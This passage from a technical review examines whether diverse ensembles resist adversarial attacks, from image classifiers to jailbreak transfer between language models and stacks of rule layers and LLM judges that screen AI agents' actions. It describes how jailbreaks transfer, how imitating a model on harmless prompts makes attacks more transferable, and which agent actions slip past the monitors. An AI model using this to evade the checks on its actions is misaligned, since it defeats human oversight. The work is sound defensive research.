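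Rathbun and colleagues tried one attack on an undefended ResNet, transformer and spiking network at once. It left them 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5% accurate, respectively, and the researchers concluded that their attack does not scale well beyond two members. The accuracy loss may also have been low because few images within the perturbation limit fool all three. But some of the results on pairs suggest that the attack was weak. When it targeted the converted spiking network together with the stronger random transformations, it cut the spiking network's accuracy to 0.5% but left the transformations at 60%, compared with 17% when they were attacked alone. One member's gradient had probably outweighed the other's.

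A smaller test shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's objective. Rathbun and colleagues built detectors that each combine two undefended networks and accept a label only if both networks give it, so each detector is a stack. Their standard pair attack is designed to make both networks misclassify an image, but if they give different wrong labels, the detector flags the image. The modified attack pushes both networks toward the same wrong label.

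| Stack | Right or flagged, standard pair attack | Right or flagged, modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 10.4% |
| Transformer and BiT, Tiny ImageNet | 85.3% | 0% |

The stack that fell to 0% combines the two designs that attacks transferred poorly between in 2021. Requiring agreement protected it from an attacker who ignored that rule, but not from one who accounted for it.

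### Language models that make the same mistakes

Large language models have less obvious differences to exploit, since most are transformers trained on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

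Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Answer-key errors can't explain a similar pattern in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between them, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters.

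*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity. A developer who uses another company's model as a second check can't assume the two models' errors are independent. But this warning concerns ordinary errors, and two models that get the same history question wrong may still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

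### Similarity on harmless prompts and jailbreak transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similarity on ordinary inputs predicts transfer. They compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 others that the model's internal activity represented most similarly to each prompt. Two models are similar if they share many of these neighbors. To measure transfer, they applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and checked how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against another.

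No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. A defender can therefore treat similarity on harmless prompts as a warning that attacks may transfer between two models, but can't assume that dissimilar models are safe from transfer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for example, a jailbreak made for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also worked on an older model with 125 million. Angell and colleagues found that similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, their transfer measure compares how prompts rank by strength on each model, so it doesn't show what share of prompts beat both.

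They also changed the similarity directly, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and no harmful ones. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated, whether they came from the fixed collection or from a new attack on the imitator. An attacker can therefore make a better practice model from harmless queries alone. A developer who trains a safeguard on the answers of the model it protects might create the same overlap by accident.

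Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much diversity comes from training a model again. For each of 25 collections of training text, they used three models trained on that text with different random seeds. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated how often each prompt got past different models' refusals.

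| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success of one model's strongest prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same original model | 0.984 | 99% |
| Only the training text | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

The tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model lost at most 8% of their success on another (last column). An attacker would use prompts like these rather than all 3,212, so the correlations can overstate how much protection a defender gains from retraining. They suggest that retraining from scratch adds real diversity and that changing the text as well adds only a little more. The single best jailbreak template did change in most cases after retraining with a new seed, so an attacker may need several.

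The correlation can be a poor guide to the attacker's success because some templates are strong against nearly every model. For a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. Removing both from the results raised the gap between the first two rows from 0.210 to 0.525. The models did differ in how they responded to particular combinations of template and request, but an attacker with a strong template can ignore those differences. These were small models facing a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who optimized against two of them at once might be hindered even less by their differences.

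*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares where attacks succeed on five commercial and open models. It divides the range of prompts into a 25-by-25 grid and records the cells in which an attack worked on each model. Across pairs of models, both were vulnerable in 48% to 69% of the cells where at least one was. Three Anthropic models overlapped no more with one another (48% to 55%) than with models from Meta and Mistral (53% to 56%). The Meta and Mistral models overlapped most, at 69%. Each model was attacked separately, so these figures don't show whether the same prompt would work on both models in a pair.

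### How many attacks a varied group needs

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) replaces pairwise transfer with a count of how many different attacks it takes to beat a given share of a group of models. A model counts as beaten if at least one of the attacks succeeds against it. The method searches for a single input that beats as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. At each step it tries a joint attack first and targets a single model only if the joint attack beats none, so it largely avoids the main weakness of transfer rates.

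One experiment compared groups of digit classifiers whose members differed only in starting weights, in starting weights and training, or in starting weights, training and design. The most varied group took the most attacks to beat, even as the attacker's limit rose. But its members may also have been harder to beat individually, which would raise the count too. A second experiment avoids most of this problem and is more convincing. When 20 varied classifiers were trained on the labels of one teacher network, the number of attacks needed to beat 85% of them fell substantially, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also took fewer attacks to beat than the groups of models they were derived from.

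So diversity can make an attacker work harder when the models protect separate systems and each new system requires a new attack. A stack protects one system, so its defender needs to know whether a single input can beat every member. Finding such an input settles the question. If the search finds only a set of two or more inputs that together beat every member, the question remains open, because that count is an upper bound and a better joint search might reduce it to one.

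## Diversity measured on gradients, and certified ensembles

An attacker with full access to a network alters an image by following the network's gradient. A developer can therefore measure diversity on gradients, by checking whether a change that raises one ensemble member's loss also raises the others'. Unlike an error table, this score describes the directions an attacker would use, so it is the diversity measure most likely to predict joint evasion.

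### Training gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add a penalty called *gradient alignment loss* (GAL) to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

Here g_a is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the image, and the sum covers every pair of members. The penalty was meant to target the most aligned pair, and the exponential is a smooth substitute for taking the highest cosine. The approximation is loose, because a perfectly aligned pair counts only 2.7 times as much as a pair at right angles.

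They tested ensembles of five networks against an attacker who knows the training images and the networks' design but not their weights. This attacker trains five similar networks and attacks those. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most effective of five attacks, which can change each pixel value by at most 0.03.

| Members | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, with GAL | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, with GAL |
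|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | 8.8% | 35.0% | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| ResNets | 8.6% | 50.0% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| A mix of designs | 10.6% | 42.4% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Most of these large gains disappear at a limit of 0.09, where the three GAL ensembles scored between 5.6% and 11.7%. GAL also added much less to a stronger defense. ResNets trained on images that fool a separate, fixed network scored 65.9% at the lower limit without GAL and 71.3% with it. All the attacks were transferred from other models and none used the defended ensemble's own gradients, so the results don't show how well the ensemble would resist an attack optimized against it directly.

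Adam and Speciel ran that kind of search. Their *gradient diversity rating* (GDR) is the chance that a random direction lowers every member's confidence in the right label, averaged over a set S of test images:

$$\text{GDR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \Pr_v\big[\,v \cdot \nabla f_i(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every member } i\,\big]$$

The rating is 0.5 for any number of identical networks and 1/2ⁿ for n networks with gradients at right angles. The rating has no simple general formula for five or more networks, but a defender can estimate it by drawing random directions and counting.

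Adam and Speciel trained three-member ensembles on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ran three white-box attacks, counting a success only if all three members gave the same wrong label. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to resist better, even relative to the product of the members' individual failure rates. At larger limits, however, the iterated gradient attack often succeeded regardless of how the ensemble was trained. Two of the three attacks covered only 500 images, and the results varied a lot. They also warn against comparing ratings across members of different quality. Three copies of one network trained on attacked images would have a rating of 0.5, against about 0.125 for three ordinary networks, and might still be harder to fool.

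The rating also measures how rare the useful directions are, which matters mainly to an attacker who guesses. For the ten linear detectors at right angles, only one direction in 1,024 lowers all ten scores, but an attacker who knows the weights can compute such a direction.

### Why the angle is not enough

A gradient describes a network at one point, and its direction may change sharply a short distance away. Suppose two networks' decision boundaries are shaped like staircases that climb the same slope, with one flat wherever the other is vertical. The boundaries are perpendicular almost everywhere, but a perturbation that moves an input across the slope crosses both.

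Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned this into a theorem. They call a network β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For two such networks F and G and an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, the chance that a change of length ε or less produces that label on both is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

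provided the denominator is positive. The two ξ terms are the networks' average losses on clean images. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's label before the change, B is the greatest length of any gradient, and S̄ is the highest cosine between the networks' gradients at any input. The square root has the same origin as the cosine formula for linear detectors: no change can point strongly along two gradients that diverge.

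Suppose the average losses add up to 0.2, ℓ_min is 4 and ε is 1. These invented cases show which terms matter.

| Gradients | Greatest length B | β | Upper bound on joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Right angles | 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Right angles | 1 | 2 | 68% |
| Same direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |

Making the gradients perpendicular barely improves the guarantee, while halving their length improves it more. Most of the guarantee disappears when the networks are less smooth. An upper bound of 68% means only that the theorem doesn't rule out attacks succeeding that often.

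Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of roughly the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine between the networks' gradients at any input. Networks whose gradients agree everywhere must therefore share some attacks. The two bounds get closer as the networks become smoother, which makes the angle between their gradients more informative.

The upper bound doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change, so it also covers a joint attack. But it uses the worst cosine and the steepest gradient over all possible inputs, and training can only control these near the training images. The bound is therefore more useful as an explanation of what makes attacks transfer than as a guarantee for any trained network.

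TRS training penalizes the absolute cosine between ensemble members' gradients and the greatest gradient length near each image. It uses the absolute value because members with opposite gradients would contradict each other. Yang and colleagues compared TRS with partial versions of it and with rival methods under a 50-step gradient attack.

| Training method | MNIST, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.01 |
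|---|---|---|
| GAL | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 37.1% |
| TRS, angle penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, angle penalty plus gradient length at the image itself | 73.4% | 15.7% |
| TRS, full version | 93.0% | 50.5% |

The third row is the most direct test of gradient diversity as a defense. An ensemble trained only for gradient diversity had no accuracy left. Yang and colleagues report that both penalties contribute in the full version, smoothness slightly more.

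DVERGE trains each ensemble member on the others' weaknesses, without using the angles between gradients. Deng and Mu (2023) explain the procedure in *Supplementary Material for Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. Given a photo of a cat and a photo of a truck, for example, DVERGE alters the cat photo within a small limit until one of member A's inner layers responds to it almost as it does to the truck. The image still looks like a cat to a person, and the other members learn to label it "cat".

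### How the three methods fared later

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found that tests using leading attacks had considerably overestimated the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer, including GAL and DVERGE. Their attack, MORA, reweights the members' gradients. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, used MORA alongside AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They trained eight ResNets per ensemble for CIFAR-10 and three for the other data sets. The perturbation limits were 0.03 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.2 for MNIST.

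| | CIFAR-10, one-step attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Fashion-MNIST, AutoAttack | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 12.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 28.5% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| TRS | 39.4% | 32.6% | 67.3% | 78.6% |

MORA gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack for these three methods on CIFAR-10. GAL, the purest use of gradient diversity, had no accuracy left under attack on any data set.

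TRS did much better, but its two penalties may not be the only reason. Its designers had reported only 15.1% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller limit of 0.02. Guo and colleagues list TRS among the ensembles trained on attacked images, which would explain why their version was more robust.

Results for DVERGE differ even more. Deng and Mu report 39.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while Guo and colleagues measured 1.7% at almost the same limit. The two groups must have trained or tested the method differently, so neither figure represents DVERGE in general.

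### Splitting an ensemble's loss

Guo and colleagues also asked what diversity would have to mean for it to determine an ensemble's loss under attack. They define it as the average of the members' worst-case losses, each under its own best attack, minus the worst-case loss of the ensemble. To get a usable formula, they treat each network as linear within the attacker's limit ε. For m members with outputs f_j, average output f̄ and correct value y, squared loss then gives

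$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - P - G - X$$

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2 \qquad G = \frac{\epsilon^2}{m}\sum_j \big(\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert^2 - \lVert\nabla \bar f\rVert^2\big)$$

$$X = \frac{2\epsilon}{m}\sum_j \big(\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert\,|f_j - y| - \lVert\nabla \bar f\rVert\,|\bar f - y|\big)$$

P is *prediction diversity*, the spread of the members' answers before any attack. G is *gradient diversity*, and X is *cross diversity*, which combines gradients with errors.

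Suppose two members give the same answer, wrong by 1, and their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. If ε is 1, each member's loss under attack is (1 + 1)², or 4. Averaging the members leaves the error at 1 but shortens the gradient to 0.71, so the ensemble's loss is 1.71², or 2.91. Gradient diversity contributes 0.50 of the reduction and cross diversity 0.59. Prediction diversity is zero because the members agree completely, so a score computed from their answers alone would miss the entire reduction.

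The cosine between gradients is also an incomplete measure, because gradient length matters too. Guo and colleagues constructed two pairs of linear models with the same cosine and the same average member loss, but ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. On CIFAR-10, as they increased the number of members up to 12, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling while the average cosine hardly changed.

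Guo and colleagues used an approximation because computing the exact diversity of two networks is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. They turn any such list into a network in which raising or lowering an input represents true or false, taking a maximum represents "or", and taking a minimum represents "and". The network reaches its highest output only if some choice satisfies the whole list.

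They then build two members from this network so that the average of their outputs never exceeds zero. This makes the ensemble's worst-case loss easy to compute, but computing the members' losses requires solving the logic problem. For this pair, the diversity is therefore harder to compute than the ensemble loss it is supposed to explain. The difficulty comes from finding the best attack on a single network, which the proof shows is already NP-hard.

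The linear approximation avoids that search by ignoring curvature, so it misses the small regions of error and the changes in gradient direction that iterated attacks exploit. Guo and colleagues considered adding second-order terms, which describe how the gradient changes, but found no closed formula for the resulting loss. The split also applies to an average of outputs, not to a stack that requires agreement.

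Their own training method adapts ADP, which trains networks to favor different wrong labels. ADP computed its diversity term on clean images, whereas theirs uses each member's predictions on images altered to attack that member. Their method reached 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the highest of the methods they compared. To isolate the effect of the diversity term, they trained the same ensembles without it and ran one automated gradient attack on both versions. The term raised accuracy under this attack from 50.8% to 52.0% on CIFAR-10, from 80.3% to 81.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 93.5% to 94.9% on MNIST.

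These gains are larger than the variation between runs, but very small compared with the effect of training on attacked images. Original ADP scored 0% under AutoAttack on all three data sets, while a version trained on attacked images scored 42.2% on CIFAR-10. The diversity term did make members choose a wider range of wrong labels under attack. This might help a stack that rejects inputs when its members disagree more than one that averages their outputs, but Guo and colleagues didn't report results for a stack that rejects inputs.

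The choice of attack also mattered more than the diversity term. One of five other attacks reduced the new method's accuracy to 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 47.9% and 80.5% under AutoAttack. Any accuracy measured this way is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate instead gives a lower limit, by proving that no change within a stated distance can make the system give a wrong answer. One method calculates the range of outputs a network could produce as the pixels vary within that distance. The exact range is slow to compute, so faster methods use a larger region that contains it. If the right label scores highest everywhere in that region, no attack within the distance can succeed. If it doesn't, the image may still be safe.

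Jonas and Evans extended this method from single networks to ensembles. The average of several networks is itself a larger network, so existing software can certify it. They also proved that a certificate for the average covers a stack of the same networks that requires all members to agree. If the right label has a higher average score than a wrong label, at least one member must score the right label higher, so the members can't all choose that wrong label and the stack won't accept it. An attacker may still be able to make the stack reject the image.

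They trained members to specialize. In the ten-member ensemble, for example, one network learned to resist attacks on images of threes, another on images of fours, and so on. The networks were small, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. On MNIST, attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.1.

| | Certified as a stack | Certified as an average | Clean images the stack rejects |
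|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained against all attacks | – | 72.7% | – |
| Two specialists | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Five specialists | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten specialists | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

By the theorem, a stack is at least as safe as the average, so the lower stack figures must come from a simpler method that Jonas and Evans also describe. That method certifies a stack whenever one member is certified on its own. Considering the members together added at most 1.2 points to that method's figures. Most of the gain therefore came from having, for each digit, one member that no permitted change could fool, and little came from combining weak members.

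This is still a useful kind of diversity. The specialist in threes was certified on 84.2% of threes but only 8.5% of all digits, so the members clearly had different strengths. But Jonas and Evans compared ten networks with one. They did not certify ten networks that were each trained against every attack, so the results don't separate the benefit of specializing from the benefit of having more networks.

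How the members divided the work also mattered. When one member learned to resist being pushed toward even digits and another toward odd ones, the pair could be certified on only 35.6% of images. That figure may understate how robust a stack of these two would be, because an attacker has to make both members give the same wrong digit, and whichever digit that is, one of them has trained to resist it. A certificate that checked each wrong label separately might give a better result.

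The increase from 72.7% to 85.6% holds against every attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 0.1, including one who knows all the weights and has unlimited computing power. None of the gains reported for GAL, DVERGE, TRS or Guo and colleagues' method has that guarantee. But the limit is narrow enough that shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can far exceed it, because black pixels along the digit's edges can turn white. Jonas and Evans acknowledge that their methods could so far handle only tiny networks.

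### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the size problem because it uses only a classifier's answers. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the right label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

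$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where distance is the straight-line kind. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the right label's share falls fastest when a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones and the attacker heads straight for it. Even then, the share doesn't reach one half until the cloud has moved by r.

A developer can smooth an ensemble in the same way, and diversity then has a calculable effect. Suppose there are two labels, and k members whose scores are averaged. Under noise, each member's score in favor of the right label is normally distributed with mean M and standard deviation s, and any two members' scores have correlation ρ. If the scores are also jointly normal, averaging reduces the spread, and the certified radius becomes

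$$r = \sigma\,\frac{M}{s}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With σ = 0.25 and M/s = 2, one member classifies 97.7% of noisy copies correctly and has a radius of 0.50. Ten members have a radius of 0.55 if their correlation is 0.8, 0.67 if it is 0.5, and 1.58 if they are uncorrelated. All of the increase in this example comes from diversity, because ten identical members would still have a radius of 0.50. Raising M/s from 2 to 2.7 in a single network would give the same improvement as using ten members with a correlation of 0.5.

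As with the linear detectors, a correlation measured under noise that is equal in every direction is relevant to the distance an attacker must cover. But the certificate doesn't require this correlation, because a defender can estimate p directly for the assembled ensemble.

Estimating p takes many samples, and Jonas and Evans note that methods that sample noise can give only probabilistic guarantees. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the right label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which supports a radius of at most 0.62 when σ is 0.25. With 100,000 copies the maximum radius is 0.95, so a sample of that size could not certify the uncorrelated ensemble's radius of 1.58. An ensemble of ten models also requires ten times as many classifications as a single model.

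### Why free-form text is different

These certificates assume a particular image and a distance small enough that the right answer can't change. Someone attacking a chatbot has no original prompt to stay close to. They can write a new one, put the request in a story, translate it or spread it over several messages, as long as the answer is still useful to them.

A defender could instead count edits, and certify that no replacement of three words gets a given request past a filter. For a 20-word request and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that certificate covers about 10¹⁷ variants, but it does not cover a paraphrase that changes every word. A few edits can also change the right answer. "How do I get into my own locked car?" and "How do I get into my neighbor's locked car?" are nearly the same string, but a filter might reasonably treat them differently.

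Adding noise to text has the same limitation. A system can randomly delete or replace words and take a vote over the results, and the vote may support a guarantee that holds up to a certain number of edits. But a certificate that covered jailbreaks in general would need a precise description of every prompt that makes the same harmful request, and neither pixel distance nor edit distance provides one.

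## Checks on AI agents' actions, measured without an attacker

No certificate covers every way of writing a harmful request, so developers who check text have to rely on measured error rates. Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) reports an unusually careful set of these measurements for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. An agent can delete a production database with a single command, so developers often check each action before it runs. One common stack combines a rule layer, which searches the action's text for dangerous patterns, with one or more *judges*, which are language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang measured same-input overlap by giving every member of the stack the same actions, which nobody had adapted to the members.

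### The actions and two ways to count a miss

The rule layer has 174 patterns and comes from an open-source system that Yang described earlier in *AgentTrust* (2026). Three of the four judges are Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions from three collections, with 560 of the actions labeled harmful enough to block.

| Corpus | All actions | Harmful actions | Missed by the rule layer |
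|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | 8 (6.2%) |
| Independent | 630 | 344 | 21 (6.1%) |
| External | 189 | 87 | 46 (52.9%) |

The miss rates on the first two corpora are low partly because the AgentTrust team fitted its rules to those cases. It tuned the rules on the internal corpus. It wrote the independent corpus after freezing a release of the rules, but whenever a case exposed a gap, it added a rule and kept the case. The external corpus, from the same project, covers other areas, such as cloud credentials, databases and software supply chains. An outside annotator relabeled every case without seeing the original label, and the corpus keeps only cases on which the two labels agreed. Even with no attacker involved, the rule layer missed more than half of the harmful actions in this corpus because the rules were not written for these areas.

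Each member answers allow, warn, block or review. Allow and warn let the action run, so they count as misses when the action is harmful. Review passes the decision to a human. Yang had no data on what the human would do, so the main count treats review as a catch and a strict count treats it as a miss. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which answered review for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. By the main count, it missed 1.4% of the 560, far fewer than any other judge. By the strict count, it missed 9.8%, only slightly fewer than the 10.9% that opus missed. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and counting review as a catch favored GPT-5.5 each time.

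### Multiplication-equivalent layers

By the main count, haiku and opus each missed 59 harmful actions, including 29 that both missed. The rule layer missed 75, and opus also missed 7 of those.

| | Haiku and opus | Rule layer and opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 471 | 433 |
| Only one misses | 30 and 30 | 68 and 52 |
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Joint misses expected from independence | 6.2 | 7.9 |
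| Q | 0.88 | −0.08 |

Yang converts the joint miss rate P into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here g is the geometric mean of the members' own miss rates. If n independent members each missed a share g of attacks, they would all miss the same attack at a rate of gⁿ, so n is the number of such members that would let through the same share of attacks as the real stack. For haiku and opus, P is 29/560, or 0.052, and g is 0.105, so n is 1.32. The second judge therefore adds about a third as much as an independent one would. For the rule layer and opus, P is 0.0125 and g is 0.119, so n is 2.06, slightly more than two independent members.

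The lowest possible value of n is 1 when the members' miss rates are equal, and it rises as those rates move apart. A stack can't miss more than its most accurate member does, so n is at least ln(p_min)/ln g, where p_min is that member's miss rate. This floor is 1 for haiku and opus, whose miss rates are equal, and 1.06 for the rule layer and opus. On the external corpus, the floor for the rule layer and a judge is 1.54 to 1.73 by the strict count, so a value of 1.75 there could mean that the two members' misses overlap almost as much as they can.

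By the strict count, the six pairs of judges have values between 1.22 and 1.44, and the four pairs that combine the rule layer with a judge have values between 1.86 and 2.09. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another. Yang also repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. An older version of sonnet missed only 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for the version in the main test, but the pairs of judges still had lower values than the pairs that included the rule layer.

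Independence is harder to establish than overlap. The rule layer and opus had only 7 joint misses, so Yang's 90% interval for the pair corresponds to a Q from about −0.46 to 0.28. Yang set bounds in advance for calling a rule layer and a judge independent, and no pair met the main bound. Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected no correlation.

### What a new member adds

Vendors usually report a check's accuracy on its own. To test whether that number predicts what a check adds to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a new member caught. The table uses the strict definition of a miss and sums the four counts, so the same action can be counted up to four times.

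| New member | Misses on its own | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer is about as accurate as the average judge but adds almost four times as much. Its lead is smaller by the main count (31 to 21), mainly because that count credits GPT-5.5 for its reviews.

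The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. They also lowered the diversity score for the rule layer and opus from 1.75 to 1.61 on the external corpus, by the main count, although the rule layer had improved and the pair still had exactly one joint miss. A defender who selected members by this score alone would have rejected a harmless improvement.

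More rules would probably not have closed the gap on the external corpus. Yang's second report on the system, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), found that a cloud rule pack raised accuracy on external cases only from 48% to 56%. The pack made no difference in categories where the danger lies in an action's meaning rather than its wording.

### How difficulty makes separate members fail together

Members can overlap even if their developers never talk to one another. The classic demonstration is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson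 then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures were independent. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many.

Some of the shared errors came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

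Despite the overlap, majority votes among three of these programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001).

They also explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee that accounts for the overlap without any contact between developers. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly built member misses input x, which measures how difficult x is. Two members built separately both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint miss rate is

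$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the multiplication argument. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Variation in difficulty alone could produce an overlap as large as the one between haiku and opus. If each judge had a 70% chance of missing any action in the hardest tenth of harmful actions, and a 4% chance of missing any other, each would miss 10.6% overall, compared with the measured 10.5%. Both judges would miss the same action 5.0% of the time, compared with the measured 5.2%, even if their errors on each action were independent.

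Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the members to come from different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

When inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent methods would. A pattern matcher and a language model are very different methods, and Yang's main counts show some of this effect once the external corpus is separated from the rest.

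| | Harmful actions | Rule layer misses | Opus misses | Both miss | Expected from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External corpus | 87 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other two corpora | 473 | 29 | 58 | 6 | 3.6 |
| All together | 560 | 75 | 59 | 7 | 7.9 |

The external corpus was very hard for the rules and very easy for opus, which lowers the correlation. Within each row, however, the two members missed more of the same actions than expected if their misses were independent (7 in total, compared with about 4). The two effects roughly cancel, so Q is near zero. Yang's comparison within each of the three corpora gives a common odds ratio of 2.18 for this pair, equivalent to a Q of 0.37, but a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

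Most of opus's answers on the external corpus came from a version that Yang had not requested. But haiku, which ran as one version throughout, has the same pattern, with 9 joint misses compared with about 5.5 expected.

The near-zero Q therefore depends on how many actions each corpus happened to contribute. Yang also ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team, and all of them missed most of the scripts. On these scripts, the overlap between the rule layer's misses and a judge's was only about halfway from the greatest possible overlap to the level expected if they were independent.

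### Difficulty or a shared weakness

Judges might also overlap because they share a specific weakness, perhaps from similar training. A defender could cover that weakness by adding a different kind of member, but an action that is hard for any check would probably get past the new member too. Yang tried to work out how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang rated every action by the share of the remaining members that missed it, then compared actions with the same rating.

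Difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the joint misses beyond what independence predicts when the other two judges rated it, and 31.8% when the rule layer was added as a rater. The figure fell because the rule layer's misses carry little information about what judges find hard. By the strict count, the two figures were 61.8% and 48.1%.

More careful analysis of the same data probably can't settle this. If all four judges have the same blind spot, the two raters will miss the same actions as the pair, and the method will count the blind spot as difficulty. The ratings are also coarse. Two raters allow only three possible scores, so actions with the same score can still differ in difficulty, and any overlap this causes will look like a shared weakness.

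Yang also marked actions that disguise a command, for instance by encoding it, as a measure that did not depend on any judge's errors. If all the judges were weak against disguises, two judges should both miss disguised actions more often than plain ones. They did so less often, but no pair of judges both missed more than three disguised actions, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

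### An attacker who can read the rules

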